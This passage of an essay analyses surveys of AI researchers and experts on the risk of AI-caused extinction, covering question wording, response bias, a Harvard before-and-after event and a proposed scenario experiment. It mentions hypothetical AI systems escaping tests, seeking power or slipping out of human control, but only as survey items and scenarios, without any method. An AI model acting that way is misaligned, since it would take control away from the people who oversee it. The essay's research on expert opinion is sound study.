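Grace (2017), who ran the survey and is concerned about AI risk herself, thought the three main groups of answers expressed the same view. On this view, AI did well on a few precisely specified problems but often failed when the problems changed slightly. Nobody knew how to make it general, and even building an AI that could live successfully as a rat was a wildly ambitious goal. Grace deferred to the researchers and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought. She may have conceded too much, since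 one general-purpose model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

Grace also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. She thought many of them assumed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so they inferred that anyone worried about AI must expect it to become dangerous soon. The two sides might have agreed about the date and disagreed about how early to start worrying, in which case correcting the supposed mistake about dates would not have changed anyone's mind.

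AI Impacts asked again in later surveys how far people's concerns about AI risk are due to misunderstandings. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and in 2023, 55% did. This is weak evidence that researchers dismiss the AI risk argument, because respondents weren't told whose concerns to consider. They could have been thinking of Stuart Russell or of a newspaper story about killer robots. The question is also one-sided. Asking a random half of the respondents about people's *lack* of concern instead would show whether researchers think misunderstandings are especially common among concerned people or common among everyone.

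### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey is the best source on wording, because it includes similar questions worded in different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random. Each question asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

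| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the question about control should have received lower answers than the other question without a time limit. Instead, its median answer was twice as high. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

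The medians exaggerate the difference, though. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them give at least 10%. That share was 47% for one question and 51% for the other, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Adding a time limit had a clearer effect, although the medians don't show it. The share giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 1% of the time.

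The same caution applies to the newest round of the survey, from December 2024, in which the median rose from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already given at least 10%, so another three or four in every hundred would have been enough to double the median. Opinion may have changed much more than that, but the doubling doesn't show that it did.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a broader question, in which they supposed that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people and divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the question in the top row of the table. The broader category should have received at least as much, since it includes other disasters and respondents were already supposing very capable AI. People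 may have given the bad outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to good ones.

Questions about timing produced larger discrepancies. Some respondents estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 years for respondents who estimated the probability for fixed dates. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast was 2116 instead of 2047, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks.

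The largest effect comes from another survey, by Karger and colleagues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), one group of respondents first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than when they answered in the usual way. The examples and the format changed together, so it isn't clear which of them had the effect. AI Impacts replies that people who mean 0.0001% and feel they must enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but percentages still aren't neutral, because being asked for one steers people towards whole numbers, just as the lightning example steers them towards tiny ones.

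When a survey question is open-ended, few respondents may mention existential risk. In a University College London survey, only 3% of researchers named it as their greatest worry, 4% mentioned alignment and control, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use, the most common answer, according to Responsible AI UK.

#### Whether worried people answered more often

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. This could happen if worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts answers that its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social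 effects of smarter-than-human machines.

People who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave a typical estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result. But the estimate from these less engaged people can hardly be the conclusion of a long argument and is closer to a measurement of intuition, so the survey is more useful for explaining disagreement than for predicting the future.

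The survey also suggests that researchers doubt the premise that AI systems will seek power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. The researchers didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, since 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

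#### What recent panels mean by a catastrophe

Newer expert panels have a similar problem with the word "catastrophe". MIT Sloan reports on a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if people carried on as usual. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in mid-2026 about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

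These experts may not disagree, because they were judging different outcomes. The institute's threshold was the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while the Delphi study also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a very bad year for fraud and hacking could approach that financial threshold without killing anyone.

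Other surveys could ask about slow and rapid progress separately, as the institute does. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree on both figures could still report very different overall risks if they disagree about how likely each case is.

A report can misdescribe survey results even when the questions were carefully worded. In an earlier wave, the institute's panelists predicted what percentage of their fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected.

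### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the argument changes anyone's mind. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to find out at a public event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

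*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at an event attended by roughly 180, of whom 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede those companies. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

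| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing before and moved up.)

The averages are less precise than they look because they depend on a few people's answers. The whole 12-point rise among those who had heard a little came from nine people, who each moved about 20 points, or one range in the middle of the scale. The experts' 4-point fall came from two people.

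The pattern fits Gates's 2022 observation that people who hadn't thought about advanced AI before seemed more likely to revise their estimates during the conversation. It also fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the skeptics already knew the arguments and barely changed their views.

But the study had no control group, so it can't show that the arguments caused the change. People who have just listened to a confident speaker may give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real changes in belief, but an audience swayed by a good speaker rather than by the arguments would show the same pattern.

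Both authors were on stage, one of them to argue for the conclusion, and the audience was self-selected and already worried. People rated their earlier exposure only after the event, so someone who found much of the talk new may have given a lower rating than they would have beforehand. This could have created part of the link between inexperience and persuasion.

#### How strong the statistical evidence is

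The paper reports that the overall result is 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to raise estimates than if a rise and a fall were equally likely. The arithmetic is correct, but this likelihood ratio unfairly favours the first hypothesis, because Kestin and Soares set the chance of an upward move at 29 in 35, the proportion they had observed among the people who moved. No other value would fit the data better, so a ratio calculated this way can never fall below 1 and so can never favour the hypothesis of no effect.

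If the two experts had each been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of both moving down would have been one in four. The best-fitting hypothesis, that experts who move always move down, makes that result certain, so it is favored by a ratio of 4 to 1. Any two people who moved in the same direction would have produced the same ratio.

A fairer comparison gives equal weight to every possible chance of an upward move, from 0% to 100%, instead of choosing the best-fitting one afterwards. The ratio for the experts then falls from 4 to about 1.3, which is almost no evidence against random changes. For the whole audience, it falls from 3,734 to about 588, so the audience's rise was very probably not due to people changing their answers at random. Neither ratio is evidence about whether the arguments or the occasion caused the rise.

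Organisers could learn more by randomly assigning people to hear either Soares or an equally able skeptic first, and then the other. If newcomers' views moved 12 points towards whichever speaker they heard first, the experiment would have measured how persuasive talks are. Even if only Soares changed people's views, he could still be wrong, since a bad argument can be more persuasive than a good one.

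### An experiment to separate the intuitions

A talk contains dozens of claims, so nobody can tell which one changed a listener's mind. A better experiment would use short scenarios that differ by one sentence. In the basic version, for example, a company in 2035 runs an AI system that does all office work better than its staff, and some researchers have warned that people could lose control of it. Participants would estimate the probability that people permanently lose control of the system.

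Six other versions each add a single sentence:

- **Agency:** the system stops after each assigned task, or it chooses its own tasks in pursuit of a goal that lasts for years.
- **Kind of evidence:** the warning rests on a theoretical argument, or on repeated tests in which similar systems escaped.
- **Speed of change:** the system reached this level over twenty years, or within one.

Concerned and skeptical participants would read all seven in random order. If they disagree because they expect different things, telling them what to assume should bring their estimates together.

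| If the groups differ mainly over | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Whether AI will act as an agent | They come closer when the scenario settles this, either way |
| How much weight theory deserves | They stay apart when the warning is theoretical and come closer when it rests on tests |
| How fast AI will change things | They come closer when the scenario fixes the speed |
| What to assume by default | They stay apart in every version |

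The result in the last row could also have causes nobody has thought of. To check, the researchers could add scenarios about another unfamiliar danger, such as an engineered microbe. If the concerned participants also gave higher estimates in those scenarios, the difference probably comes from their assumptions about new dangers in general.

The researchers would have to decide beforehand how to measure "closer". Suppose the concerned group averages 20% and the skeptics 1% in the basic version, and 30% and 10% when the system has its own goal. The gap grows slightly in percentage points, from 19 to 20, but shrinks a great deal in odds, because the concerned group's odds go from 25 times the skeptics' to about four times. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either finding.

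Scenarios can also expose reasons that people invent afterwards. Researchers could ask participants at the start what their estimate depends on. If someone says they are worried because AI will have its own goals, but their estimate stays the same when the scenario rules such goals out, the estimate probably depends on something else. However, people who read seven similar scenarios will notice what is changing and may adjust their answers because they think they should. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only the answers to the first scenario each person read, but they would lose most of the data.

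#### Restating the other side's view

Before any of this, participants should show that they understand the view they reject. Each would write a short statement of it, and three people who hold that view would judge, without knowing who wrote it, whether they could accept it as their own. Those who failed would get the judges' comments and try again. This is a harder test than the researchers' own check in the 2023 collaboration, and it would make misunderstanding a much less likely explanation for any remaining disagreement.

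Participants would have to take the test under supervision or in conversation, because a language model could write an acceptable statement in seconds. Restating a view might also make it more attractive. Researchers could measure that effect by having a random half of the participants do the exercise after reading the scenarios instead of before. They should also keep the results of people who never pass, because removing them would leave a group that is unusually patient with its opponents and so unrepresentative of people in the dispute.

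#### How many people it would need

Small studies often miss real effects. Suppose the researchers also want to know whether people who are more familiar with instrumental convergence worry more, and expect a correlation of 0.23, as strong as the one in Field's survey. The usual formula for the number of people is

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. With *r* = 0.23, *z* is 0.234 and *n* is about 146. With Field's 111 respondents, the chance of detecting a correlation of that size was only about 68%.

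Even 146 people may be too few. Small studies tend to overestimate the correlations they detect, because only those that happen to come out large reach statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.15, the study would need about 347 people. A larger sample also wouldn't show the direction of causation. The researchers control what each scenario says, so they can draw conclusions about its effects, but they don't control how much a participant has already read.

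Detecting a difference between the two groups' reactions to a scenario takes about four times as many people as detecting a reaction of the same size in both groups combined. Finding newcomers has also become harder since September, when warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew the attention of many non-experts, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Experts are easier to find. AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and paid respondents $50 each. If 10% responded, recruiting 347 participants would take about 3,500 invitations and cost roughly $17,000 at the same payment, though participants would probably need to be paid more than $50 for an hour of scenarios and restatements.
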